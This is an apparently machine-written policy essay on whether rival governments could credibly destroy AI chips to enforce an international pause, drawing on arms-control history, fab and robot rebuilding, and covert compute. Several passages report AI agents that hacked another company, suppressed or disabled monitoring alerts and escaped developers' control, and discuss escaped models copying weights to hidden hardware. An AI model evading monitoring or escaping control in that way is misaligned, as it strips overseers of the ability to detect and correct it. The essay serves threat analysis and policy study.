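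Buterin meant his examples as triggers for a slowdown, and they would be poor triggers for destroying data centres. Unemployment would pass 25% in Plan A even if everyone obeyed the rules. A super-pandemic might come from somewhere other than AI, and an intelligence explosion might finish before it killed anyone. A better trigger would be something inspectors could see directly, such as a government shutting them out of a data centre for 24 hours. This would also make misuse more obvious, since a leader who destroyed chips without a trigger could not pretend to be enforcing the deal. But a careful cheat would let inspectors in but tamper with their equipment, and no rule of this kind would cover a dispute about whether a new training method was too dangerous.

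Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour it. He asks who would make the agreement, and observes that people have rushed past various events they once considered obvious red lines. This is a serious problem for any trigger that leaves the final decision to a politician. By the time the event happens, the politician knows what would be lost by honouring the promise and has advisers who can argue that this case is different. An advance agreement could still give a leader who wanted to act a legal basis and a ready policy, but it would do little to sway one who wanted an excuse not to.

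### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres if they detect a violation, without human approval. In principle, this would completely solve the problem of willingness, because a potential cheat could no longer hope that the other side's president would hesitate. The response would also take only minutes.

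It makes false alarms much more dangerous. Suppose that each country has a system that assesses the evidence once a day and wrongly detects a violation once in 10,000 assessments. Over ten years, the two systems would make about 7,300 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

Bringing this below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 730,000. Nobody could establish such a low rate by experience, since a single system making one assessment a day would take 2,000 years to make 730,000 assessments. The two governments could test the systems on simulated violations, but could not be sure that the simulations resembled real cheating. A single false alarm would destroy both countries' data centres, because the other system would detect the attack and retaliate.

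The systems would also be a target. In California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, the state's attorney general noted that the company had found agents inside its own systems that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Agents that can suppress an alert might also learn to fake one. If they did, an automatic system would give a hostile state or an uncontrolled AI a way to destroy most of the world's compute.

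Plan A includes a related step, but only at the end. Alexander describes governments giving AI the final say over dangerous systems such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are very certain that the AI is fully aligned. Davidson's proposal would be most useful in the years before that. Because governments did not trust some AI systems to do research, they would have to trust others with bombs before anyone could be certain that those systems were aligned.

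A safer compromise would be to automate only the reversible step. If a monitoring system raised an alarm, the rival's chips would stop receiving permission to run, and the leaders would have to decide whether to restore it. If they hesitated, the chips would stay off. A false alarm every decade or two would be tolerable if each country lost only a day or two of computing, and people would still decide whether to destroy anything. But this works only if the cheating country has not already disabled the switches.

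### What companies and officials did in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company announced it on the 21st. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. He sued 118 days after the announcement. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

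The delay does not show how fast California could have acted in an emergency, because the attack was over, OpenAI had already stopped the tests, and a prosecutor needs time to build a case. The state chose to ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, hand over any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, having publicly disclosed 27. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to about $400,000, although a court could count the violations differently. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified.

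Federal officials might get a more direct power under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, but the bill would limit it severely. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a judge in Washington would have to agree. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

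Those 72 hours are a fifth of the length of Davidson's intelligence explosion in 2033 and five times its length in 2040. The word "imminent" could be a bigger problem, because a company that deliberately started an intelligence explosion, and still seemed to control its models, might not meet the test until the explosion was nearly over. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. After a backlash from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft concerns individual models and would give nobody the power to destroy chips, so at most it indicates how much proof an AI company thinks the government should need before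 it intervenes.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. But a company that supports such a power in general gives up nothing until someone uses it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the chance to stop a single set of hacking tests, at little loss to the company, and decided to let the tests continue.

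## What does the record of destroying weapons and nuclear plants show?

No government has destroyed AI chips under an agreement like Plan A, so the nearest evidence comes from weapons and nuclear plants. Rival states have destroyed thousands of weapons by agreement, but it took years. Attackers have wrecked nuclear plants in minutes, usually in much weaker countries. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 are the only case that involves a large company's computing, and they happened during a war.

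### Missiles and chemical weapons destroyed by agreement

The closest match is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which two hostile superpowers destroyed working weapons while each watched the other. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the three years after it came into force in June 1988, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a combined rate of about two and a half a day, according to figures in the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

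Inspectors had the first 90 days to visit every declared site, 31 of them American and 133 Soviet, and check the declared numbers. The destruction began before they had finished. By the end of August 1988, the Soviet Union was eliminating missiles at seven of its eight designated sites. Crews blew up unarmed missiles, burned their rocket stages or cut them in half. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination, which took 129 teams. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's former missile plants to make sure that it was not producing replacements. A destroyability commitment would need similar monitoring at the fabs.

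The INF Treaty is good evidence that rivals can verify destruction, but weaker evidence that they would carry it out in an emergency. The parties destroyed their missiles at the start of the deal, when relations between them were improving, whereas under Plan A two governments would destroy their chips at the end, after one had cheated or the two had fallen out. The INF parties also gave up much less, since both kept the long-range missiles that protected them from each other, and no company or voter depended on SS-20s for income.

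Chemical weapons took far longer to destroy. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with nerve agent, on 7 July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced that day that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. The United States had originally promised to finish its share, nearly 30,000 tonnes, within ten years (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). It took 26 years, partly because people living near the sites objected to burning the chemicals and pressed the army to neutralise them instead. Destroying chips would not require such care, so the delay is a poor guide to how quickly a data centre could be put out of use.

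The convention is more informative about hidden stocks. According to IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, eight countries declared chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States held 95% of the total. Syria held very little by comparison and may not have declared all of it. OPCW investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018, after it had joined the convention. Three days after the last munition declared by any country was destroyed, American officials signed over money at the OPCW's headquarters for work that included eliminating the rest of Syria's programme.

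Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed everything it declared and still be wrong about what it has left. They could make the same mistake with chips, although a small remainder would matter less. A few tonnes of nerve agent can kill thousands of people immediately, while a few thousand hidden chips would probably need years to produce anything like superintelligence.

### Agreements that did not last

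The INF Treaty failed because of a single new missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* gives the sequence. The United States first accused Russia of breaking the treaty in July 2014. American officials doubted for much of the next two years that Russia had deployed the missile, but a senior general confirmed in March 2017 that it had. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left that August, five years after the first accusation. Russia denied any violation throughout and made accusations of its own.

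American intelligence believed that Russia had developed the missile through tests that were each legal. Russia fired it more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI developer could similarly reach a forbidden capability by combining two permitted lines of research, and inspectors who approved each one separately would see nothing wrong.

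The treaty also had a standing body for settling disputes, which 1a3orn finds missing from Plan A. The Special Verification Commission had met 26 times by 2001 and produced 16 amendments to the inspection rules. It was useful while both sides wanted the treaty to work, but it could not settle the argument over the missile. China's absence from the treaty made matters worse, because Moscow and Washington both complained that the treaty stopped them from matching Chinese missiles. A two-country deal on AI chips would face the same complaint if Europe or India caught up.

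The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is a better guide to the difference between switching something off and destroying it. Within about six months, Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when President Trump, who had not signed the deal, pulled the United States out in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. It could restart the stored centrifuges but not use the concrete-filled core. Chips that have merely stopped receiving permission to run could likewise be restarted.

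Inspections can stop for reasons unrelated to cheating. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A rule that shutting inspectors out of a data centre for 24 hours should trigger destruction would therefore need an exception for emergencies like the pandemic. A government that wanted to cheat could then wait for an emergency or invent one.

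### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli fighter-bombers destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and Israel lost nobody. Several American leaders later credited it with preventing Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear bomb by the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that bombing the Osiraq reactor achieved very little. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs. French technicians worked there every day and international inspectors visited regularly, so they would probably have noticed any attempt to make it, and France could then have cut off the fuel.

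Experts disagreed widely about how dangerous the reactor was, even though they knew its design. Below are the estimates of its annual plutonium output that Reiter collects, and how long the reactor would take at each rate to produce five kilograms, the minimum he gives for an advanced bomb.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 7 months |
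| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. Israel, which had the most to fear, made the highest estimate and acted on it. Governments judging an unfamiliar AI technique would have much less evidence than a reactor's design provides, and their estimates would probably differ more.

The raid also led Saddam to release his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and tell him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while his staff worked elsewhere.

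The best argument for the raid is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter describes Jeremy Tamsett's view that this was because losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which proved much harder than making plutonium. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved several other problems, such as how to make the explosive lenses that set off a bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, still counts the attack as a success, along with Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. In its view, both programmes were delayed much longer than the technical damage alone would explain.

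*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used newer Iraqi sources and found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. This account is the most convincing because it explains both why the programme grew and why Iraq still had no bomb.

Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the results of an attack depend on how advanced the target's program is. A country that has just started may decide that rebuilding is not worth it. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and more people in power want it to. The United States and China are both advanced in AI, so even Osirak may be too encouraging a comparison.

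Iraq had never agreed to let Israel bomb its reactor. A country in Plan A might be less bitter about losing its chips, because it would have accepted the risk beforehand and its rival would lose its chips too. But its generals could still conclude that they should build the next data centre where nobody else could reach it.

### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Having learned from Osirak, Iran built one of its enrichment plants, Fordow, inside a mountain. In June 2025, after more than a week of Israeli strikes on Iran, American bombers attacked Fordow with some of the largest conventional bombs ever made. The United States also hit the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan.

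Officials disagreed about how much damage the strikes had done. President Trump said they had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, estimated that they had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. In early July, the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors had also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved before the strikes.

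The estimates measured different things. Repairing a plant, enriching uranium again and building a bomb all take different amounts of time, and the surviving uranium could make building a bomb much faster. A government that bombed its rival's data centres would also struggle to estimate how far it had set the rival back. It could photograph the ruined buildings from space, but it would not know how many chips had survived or whether the owner had removed some beforehand. It would learn much more by seizing the site, which is one point in favour of Plan A's use of soldiers.

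Nor did the strikes settle the matter for long. By early March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

### The red line in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. The US government took nine days to publish its finding, with high confidence, that Syrian government forces were responsible. The next day Obama said he had decided to use force but would ask Congress first. Neither house held a full vote. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would hand over its chemical weapons instead.

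The threat had some value, because Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept some, and the attacks continued. A country caught starting an intelligence explosion could make a similar offer, surrendering its declared data centres after copying the new weights to another site.

The delay is just as relevant, because 24 days passed between the attack and the agreement, and the intelligence explosion that Davidson describes for 2033 would take only 15. The evidence was clear after nine days, and the United States had far more military power than Syria and would not have lost its own economy by striking. Under Plan A, a president would have to decide faster, on less clear evidence, and accept much greater losses.

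### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

By 2026, some American-owned data centres were already in roughly the position Plan A recommends, in foreign countries and within easy reach of an adversary. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company, had sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), across the Gulf from Iran. Iranian drones attacked them on 1 March. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

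Drones directly hit two of the UAE sites, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that water used to put out fires did further harm. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

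About a dozen core cloud services failed, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*, a Reuters report on GDN Online. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down at about the same time, although the bank did not directly blame AWS. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this did not help many customers because the UAE region lost two of its three sites at once.

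Early estimates of the recovery time were too hopeful. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that recovery could take a day or longer. Within days, AWS warned that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 23 March (The National, 2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. It was still trying to restore two more in the UAE, according to AFP's report in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

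A data centre is evidently easy to disable. It depends on power, cooling and an intact building, so an attacker does not have to hit every rack of servers. Iran disabled its target without sending soldiers, and the first drone in Bahrain did not even hit the site. Kokotajlo's plan for seizing sites may therefore be more elaborate than a government needs if it only wants to stop the work there for a few months.

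Stopping the work at one site is much easier than stopping it everywhere. AWS said that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A country with automated AI researchers could do the same unless its rival disabled nearly all its large sites at about the same time. AWS did not say how many of its chips still worked. A site that is beyond repair as a data centre can still contain thousands of chips that someone could remove and install elsewhere.

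These strikes cannot show whether attacking data centres would start a war, because one was already under way. But they gave other owners a reason to protect their sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that the UAE was considering putting data centres underground. A destroyability commitment would have to forbid this, even though it is a sensible precaution for the UAE.

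### Why chips would be a harder case

Governments have acted fastest when they needed nobody's permission and the target could not retaliate in kind. The Belfer Center's brief counted only three limited attacks on nuclear plants up to 2011. The attackers generally chose countries suspected of working towards a bomb and avoided those about to get one. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but decided against it. Plan A requires a government to strike an equally powerful state when that state is most dangerous, which governments have nearly always avoided.

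The rival's consent is supposed to make up for this, but no case in the record tests that idea, because none involved both consent and urgency. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy missiles under the INF Treaty, but they weren't acting in an emergency. Israel saw Iraq's Osirak reactor as an urgent threat and bombed it without Iraq's consent.

The things destroyed in these cases were also worth little to anyone but a government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of 16 Nvidia H100s in 2025 as about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. A lorry carrying 1,000 of them would hold $31 million of chips that thousands of companies would like to buy. Inspectors overseeing their destruction would have to guard against theft by staff and smugglers as well as cheating by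 the government. They would also have far more to count, since the world already has the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, compared with 2,692 missiles.

Ordinary people use AI hardware and would notice its loss within minutes, whereas they had never relied on SS-20 missiles and did not notice when the last one exploded. AWS's customers could move to other regions in March because those regions had spare computers, but after mutual destruction of AI hardware, far too few chips would remain for everyone to do the same.

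Missiles and reactors were also slow to replace. The INF inspectors had one main assembly plant to watch in each country, and the missiles those plants used to make were banned in both countries. Fabs that survived, by contrast, would still be making chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and their owners could argue that closing them would punish people who had nothing to do with the breach.

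## What danger would remain after the chips were gone?

Even if the United States and China lost every chip the deal kept destroyable, they would still have the old chips in cold storage, any chips they had hidden, copies of their AI models and everything their researchers had learned. If enough fabs or robots survived, they could also replace what they had lost. In most cases, destruction would only delay a defector, and the length of the delay would depend on how far the defector had got and how much hardware it needed to finish.

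### The reserves in cold storage

This table gives rough amounts of hardware before and after destruction, based on the shares of compute that Davidson cites in his article for Forethought and his estimate of 10,000-fold growth by 2040. In the table, 100 units is all the AI compute in the world when the deal begins.

| | Share in 2040 under the deal | Units in 2040 | Share after destruction | Units after destruction |
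|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 350,000 | 80% | 80 |
| China | 20% | 200,000 | 8% | 8 |
| Everyone else | 45% | 450,000 | 12% | 12 |

The United States would lose more than 99.9% of its compute, but it would go from having 1.75 times as much as China to having 10 times as much.

The United States has the most compute, so cheating is less risky for it than for China, which has more to fear from being caught and more to lose by punishing an American breach. The threat of punishment therefore deters the United States least, even though it could finish an intelligence explosion soonest.

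Other countries would do worst. Their share would fall from 45% to 12% because of a quarrel between two governments they don't control. They would have good reason to mediate and to keep some chips where neither government could reach them.

If China could keep a reserve of 40 units of compute instead of eight, the American lead would shrink to 2 to 1. The world's protected compute would rise by about a third, from 100 units to 132, so the race that followed would be only slightly faster overall. But on Davidson's figures, China's own project would run about three times faster than with eight units. The United States would give up much of the advantage that made the deal acceptable.

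The two governments could also argue about the starting shares. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimates that the United States has 46% of the world's computing capacity and China 21% (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's figures cover all computing, not just AI chips, so they don't contradict Davidson's 80% and 8%. But reserves based on Wu's figures would leave America with a lead of little more than 2 to 1, so negotiators would probably fight hard over what to count.

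### What the defector could copy

Davidson expects a defector to start copying its latest weights and methods to other locations long before soldiers arrive, and to keep doing so throughout the intelligence explosion. Destroying the data centres would then erase only the progress made since the last copy.

Plan A includes some protection against this. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the data centres would have such slow connections that sending out the weights would take decades, and that guards would search people for USB drives. If a model's weights filled ten terabytes, making the transfer take 20 years would mean limiting the connection to about 127 kilobits per second, roughly twice the speed of a dial-up modem. A research site might manage at that speed, but it would be too slow for a data centre with a million customers online.

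These precautions are meant mainly to stop a thief or an AI system trying to escape. A government that has decided to cheat owns the building and employs the guards, so only the rival's auditors would be there to stop it. A slow connection also wouldn't keep research findings from getting out. A new training method might be a few pages of text and code, which would take about a second to send even at that speed, and an engineer could also remember it.

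The value of the copies depends on who has them. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would take a year on America's reserve. On China's, a tenth of the size, it would take about five years. Now suppose that one country cheats, completes a third of the work and copies everything out before both lose their new chips. If both then race on their reserves, they would need the following times to finish:

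| Country that cheated | Time for the United States to finish | Time for China to finish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 months | 5 years |
| China | 1 year | 3 years and 4 months |

An American defector would stay far ahead, but a Chinese defector would be overtaken unless it had completed more than 80% of the work before losing its chips. Beyond that point, the copies would outweigh America's entire hardware advantage.

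The example assumes nobody builds new chips. Davidson thinks China would probably have caught up in chip technology by then, as well as in algorithms, because Plan A makes AI research public. Given China's strength in manufacturing, he finds it very plausible that China would end up dominant. The United States would regain its old lead in hardware, but China would keep what it had learned.

People might still be able to use some of the defector's results without the chips. In a few days of research, millions of expert-level AI systems could design a biological weapon or find a new way to break into computer networks.

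### Hidden chips

Governments might fail to find 1.5% of existing chips. Alexander assumes the worst case, in which China has hidden them and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI possible. He writes that, by the AI Futures Project's calculations, such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage.

That estimate puzzled a reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The pause begins in 2030, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and the reader wondered why the covert project seemed to need until about 2044 to do the remaining year of work.

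The group replied that the hidden project would have very little compute. In the scenario, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The group estimates that the project has about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

A short calculation gives a similar answer. If r is how many times slower research becomes when compute falls tenfold, then a thirtieth of the compute turns one year's work into:

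r^(log₁₀ 30) ≈ r^1.48 years

The project takes about 11 years if r is 5, Davidson's figure, and 14 if it is 6, Larsen's best guess. Larsen's 80% range for r, 3.5 to 8, gives six to 22 years, so "more than a decade" is a reasonable central estimate but not a safe minimum. Larsen acknowledges that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

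A project could save years by stealing the weights of a leading model. It could also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Larsen wants researchers to study this further. Plan A's timetable assumes that governments will soon be confident that they can prevent theft. Larsen says they could extend the pause if they weren't confident, but would eventually have to agree on whether theft was possible.

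Chip failures could also slow the project down. One commenter on the announcement believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that began in 2029 would need a steady supply of smuggled replacements, and every delivery would be another chance to catch it. The group estimates only about a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It expects to be very confident by then that no such project exists, partly because of better monitoring and reliable lie detectors. One member thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors will arrive under the plan.

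But the decade starts when the hidden project does, which could be years before the other chips are destroyed. If the deal collapsed in 2037, a project begun in 2029 would already have had eight years and would no longer need to hide. China could move the project's staff and methods to the reserve, which would contain about 16 million H100 equivalents if it matched China's stock at the start of 2029. The hidden half-million would add only about 3%, so the project's main value by then would be its secret research.

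New chips would be much more useful to hide than old ones. According to another commenter on the announcement, the plan aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of compute. The remaining 0.1% of the stock in 2040 would be 1,000 units, ten times all the compute in the world when the deal began. Unverified chips would not necessarily be hidden, and they would be hard to gather in one place. But inspectors would have to leave a far smaller share unverified as the stock grew to keep the amount that might escape destruction constant.

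### Doing more with fewer chips

A better algorithm has much the same effect as extra hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures this effect as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of two means getting the same result with half the compute. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says that every leading AI company regularly finds such improvements. He says many are around 1.2-fold, some are around twofold, and occasionally one is around tenfold.

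A covert project with a thirtieth of the leading companies' compute could therefore make up the difference with one very large improvement (10×) and two medium ones (2× each), which together give a 40-fold gain. That seems likely to take less than a decade, but the improvements might not help a project with so little hardware.

One participant in the discussion of Plan A says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the improvements give their full benefit only in very large training runs. This would greatly limit what a small project could gain from public research. Suppose ten years of research makes the largest runs 100 times more efficient. If 90% of that progress, measured in factors of ten, depends on scale, a small project becomes only about 1.6 times more efficient, but if half of it does, the project becomes 10 times more efficient and much of its disadvantage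 disappears.

Another commenter thinks researchers will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He therefore considers it a serious mistake to concentrate on large data centres, and would prevent researchers from sharing their discoveries. Someone from the AI Futures Project replied that this secrecy would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that the commenter's proposal to place officials from both countries in each other's laboratories would let both governments learn the method anyway, and each could then run it secretly.

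History suggests that a sudden shortcut to much more efficient AI is unlikely. The human brain proves that intelligence can run on very little power, but researchers have tried to imitate it for decades without finding such a shortcut. That is weaker evidence about the 2030s, when enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems would be at work under Plan A. Most would be working on alignment and other problems, and rules would restrict the search for more efficient methods. But some of the alignment work would probably turn up such methods by accident, as the group behind Plan A accepts.

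The reserves raise a different problem, because they would be large enough to benefit from methods that depend on scale. Destroying the other chips would return the world to the hardware of about 2030, but people would still know the algorithms of 2040, including published ones that governments had banned. If those algorithms were 100 times more efficient, and sped up research as much as 100 times more chips would, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks on the reserves. The overhang in 2040 would have been six factors of ten, four from chips and two from algorithms, and destroying the chips would remove only the first four.

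Davidson suggests designing leading AI software and hardware so closely together that the software runs very inefficiently on anyone else's chips. He means this to hinder covert projects, but it could also slow a race on the old reserves. It would work only until somebody adapted the software, which expert-level AI would be well suited to do. He also favours algorithms that need a lot of compute, so that small projects could not use them.

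### Fabs and robots

In the middle of Davidson's range, the world's compute grows by about 60% a year in the late 2030s. The stock is then so much larger than the reserves that the fabs could match all the reserves in about two hours, compared with about two days in early 2033. If the fabs of 2040 survived and ran at the same rate for a month, they would produce nearly 400 times as much compute as the reserves contain. An intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take less than a week.

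These figures ignore the electricity, cooling and buildings that new chips need, which an attacker might have wrecked along with the old chips. But even if rebuilding went 100 times more slowly, the fabs' output would match the reserves in just over a week. Destroying the chips and leaving the fabs alone would therefore achieve very little by the end of the decade.

Fabs are slow to replace today. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced fabs rely on to print the finest circuits. A commenter on Plan A dates China's attempt to build its own machines to about 2019. He cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in 2025, and that the government wants the machine to make working chips by 2028. Meeting that target would mean nine years of work on one type of machine, even with experienced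 staff and much of the existing supply chain to draw on. Another commenter guesses that if governments deliberately dismantled the entire supply chain, the world would need 10–20 years to rebuild it and train leading models again.

With the billions of robots that Davidson expects, rebuilding could be much faster. Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take, because no economy has ever had so much automated labour. But the robots would have complete designs for the fabs, and if enough chips survived in the reserves or in the robots themselves, they would also have expert-level AI to direct the work.

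Destruction would therefore have to include both fabs and robots, which Davidson says would mean destroying the vast majority of the physical economy. He thinks it unlikely that either government would go through with it.

It would cost a government far less to destroy only selected targets, such as the lithography machines, and leave the rest of the fab and most of the robots intact. That might be enough in 2032, when the machines would still be hard to replace, but by 2040 the surviving robots might be able to replace them quickly. The cheaper approach would work best early in the deal, when there would also be the least compute to destroy.

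### When a dangerous system is already running elsewhere

A model that has escaped, or that its owner has copied to a hidden site, keeps running after the declared data centres stop. Running a finished model takes much less hardware than developing a better one. If each copy needed 16 H100s, the covert project could run about 31,000 copies on its half a million H100s. If those copies were as capable as the best human experts, they would amount to a large research institute that could work day and night and that nobody could inspect.

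The system might not need a data centre. Copies could run on rented servers, in factories or on the chips inside robots, depending on how much hardware they needed. Being able to destroy declared data centres would not help if copies had spread to large numbers of personal computers, a situation Barnett and colleagues were not sure anyone could deal with.

Destroying the chips might even make things worse. Alexander describes a world in which AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the leading models do and alert people to suspicious behaviour. Such systems would presumably also find and repair software flaws before an escaped model could use them. Most of them would run in the data centres being destroyed. The escaped model might lose some of its copies, but far fewer systems would be working against it, and governments would have just wrecked each other's economies.

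Alexander also says people should be ready to trade with escaped AIs instead of treating them as complete enemies. That might be sensible if a system wanted something harmless, such as computing time, but governments would have much less to offer it after the chips were destroyed.

An escaped system could do less damage in a world with few robots and little compute. One commenter on Plan A argues that it would first have to build robots, factories and weapons, which people would see, unless it could invent something like an unstoppable army of microscopic machines in a basement. In the world of Plan A, though, factories and robots would already exist, and a secret project with a better AI could try to take them over. It might also try to move a few per cent of the huge computing clusters out of its rival's reach. Destroying robots as well as chips would remove that shortcut, but only if governments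 acted before the system had used it.

The table below sets out what destruction would achieve, assuming that it worked exactly as planned.

| Situation when the chips are destroyed | Effect on the danger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous system exists, nobody has copied anything important, fabs and robots are gone, and governments quickly agree on new limits | Ends it for as long as the new limits hold | Nobody can restart the work without breaking another agreement |
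| The same, but governments race on their reserves | Delays it, perhaps by a year or less | The old chips survive, and published algorithms make them more useful |
| The defector has copied unfinished weights and methods | Delays it, for example by eight months if an American project was a third finished | The defector continues from where it stopped |
| Fabs survive | Delays it by days or weeks in the late 2030s | New chips soon outnumber the reserves |
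| Fabs are gone but robots survive | Delays it for an unknown time, probably shorter each year | Robots can rebuild the fabs |
| Only a small covert project continues, using ordinary methods | Delays it, possibly for years | The project has very little compute, but may have started years earlier |
| Someone has a method that works on modest hardware | Does almost nothing | The remaining chips are enough |
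| A finished dangerous system is running on other hardware | Does little, and could make matters worse | The system survives, while many of the AI systems that could resist it do not |

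## Are there better ways to get the same protection?

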